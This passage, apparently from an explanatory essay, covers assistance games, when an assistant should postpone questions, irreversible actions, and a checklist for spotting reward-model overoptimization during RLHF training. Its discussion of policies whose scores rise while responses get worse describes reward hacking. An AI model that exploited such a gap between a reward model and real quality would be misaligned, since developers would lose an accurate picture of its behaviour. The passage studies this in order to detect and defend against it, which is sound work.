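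The robot can also put off questions that will probably never matter. Shah imagines a household robot that asks where its owner would like to hide if aliens landed. The answer is part of the owner's preferences, but the robot can wait to ask until aliens seem likely to land. In a less extreme case, suppose a situation has a 1% chance of arising, knowing the owner's preference would then add 0.5 in value, and asking subtracts 0.01. Asking now would add only 0.005 on average, for a net loss of 0.005. If the robot waits and the situation arises, asking then has a net gain of 0.49. Assistance also lets the robot learn by watching. For example, it can see Alice collecting ingredients and fetch a mixing bowl.

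Shah says the paper considers what an optimal agent would do, not how to build one. Later research has started to address how to build one. *AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes a scalable way to solve assistance games, the kind of problem the paper considers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives efficient learning methods for a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

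The main risk of postponing a question is that the answer may come after an irreversible step. Suppose the crust uses the last of the butter, and Alice might need it for something worth 2 to her. Making the crust early gains 0.25 over waiting, so the robot should wait if the chance that she needs the butter exceeds 12.5%. An optimal agent would take this into account, but only if it knew that the butter was irreplaceable and that Alice might need it.

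A system that is still learning often can't identify which steps are irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) points out that such a system will inevitably make some irreversible mistakes while exploring. In its method, people label some of the situations the system has reached as reversible or irreversible. The system is trained to avoid the irreversible ones and requests help when it is stuck. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead lets the system hand decisions to an advisor while it learns the reward. It proves that the system can achieve most of the possible value over the long term, given certain assumptions about the advisor.

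A developer can undo a round of a language model's training by restoring a saved version, so it is reasonable to postpone questions about behaviour that training may never produce. Releasing the model or letting it act on real systems can have consequences that restoring a saved version won't reverse, so questions about those actions should come first.

### Treating each stop as provisional

A developer who stops collecting comparisons can keep some money for later. The signs in the table are reasons to check whether more comparisons have become worthwhile.

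| Sign | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the original model exceeds the budget | The comparisons may not cover the new responses | Harmless changes in style also increase divergence |
| Several reward models disagree more about new responses than about old ones | The comparisons don't settle which new responses are better | The models can agree and all be wrong |
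| People start to prefer an earlier version of the policy | Higher scores no longer mean better responses | Small samples vary by chance |

The table omits the reward model's own score because training almost always raises it, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes.

The developer should measure divergence separately for different kinds of prompt. If divergence is 40 on a tenth of prompts and 0.5 on the rest, the average of 4.45 is still within a budget of 5. Even a low figure for every kind of prompt doesn't guarantee coverage, as the invented sources showed.

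To measure disagreement, the developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and see how often they choose different winners among pairs of new responses. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) calls this disagreement a crude guide to which comparisons are most informative, and notes that choosing comparisons this way made results worse on some tasks in early RLHF research. Disagreement may still be useful as a warning. The paper's own method needs only one reward model, because it estimates the uncertainty in that model's final layer.

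A win rate against the original model becomes less informative as it approaches 100%, so the developer should also compare each version with the previous one. If people prefer the new version in 45% of 1,000 judgements, it is probably worse, but 49% could easily be due to chance. Frequent checks will cause some false alarms, which are acceptable if a follow-up test is cheap.

None of these studies tested the following procedure as a whole, but it combines their main findings:

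1. Before training, save the original model and all the comparisons, and set the divergence budget.
2. Save versions during training and check for the three signs at regular intervals.
3. If one appears, pause training and collect a few hundred comparisons between responses from the current version and the previous one.
4. Test how well the reward model predicts these answers. If it predicts them about as well as it predicted held-out answers about the original model's responses, and people don't prefer the earlier version, resume training.
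5. Otherwise, return to the best saved version and estimate what a full batch would gain. If the batch is worth its cost, collect it, retrain the reward model on all the comparisons, and train again from the original model. If not, keep the saved version.

In step 4, suppose the reward model predicted 72% of the earlier answers but only 58% of 300 new ones. The margin of error on the second figure is about 6 points, so the drop is probably real. The data may have lost coverage, or the two new responses in each pair may be so similar in quality that people disagree about them too. Having two people judge each pair would help distinguish these explanations. If they agree as often as before, the reward model is probably missing something, and more comparisons could help.

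These checks should continue after training ends. The policy no longer changes, but users may send new kinds of prompts, and the responses can raise questions that the earlier comparisons didn't answer.
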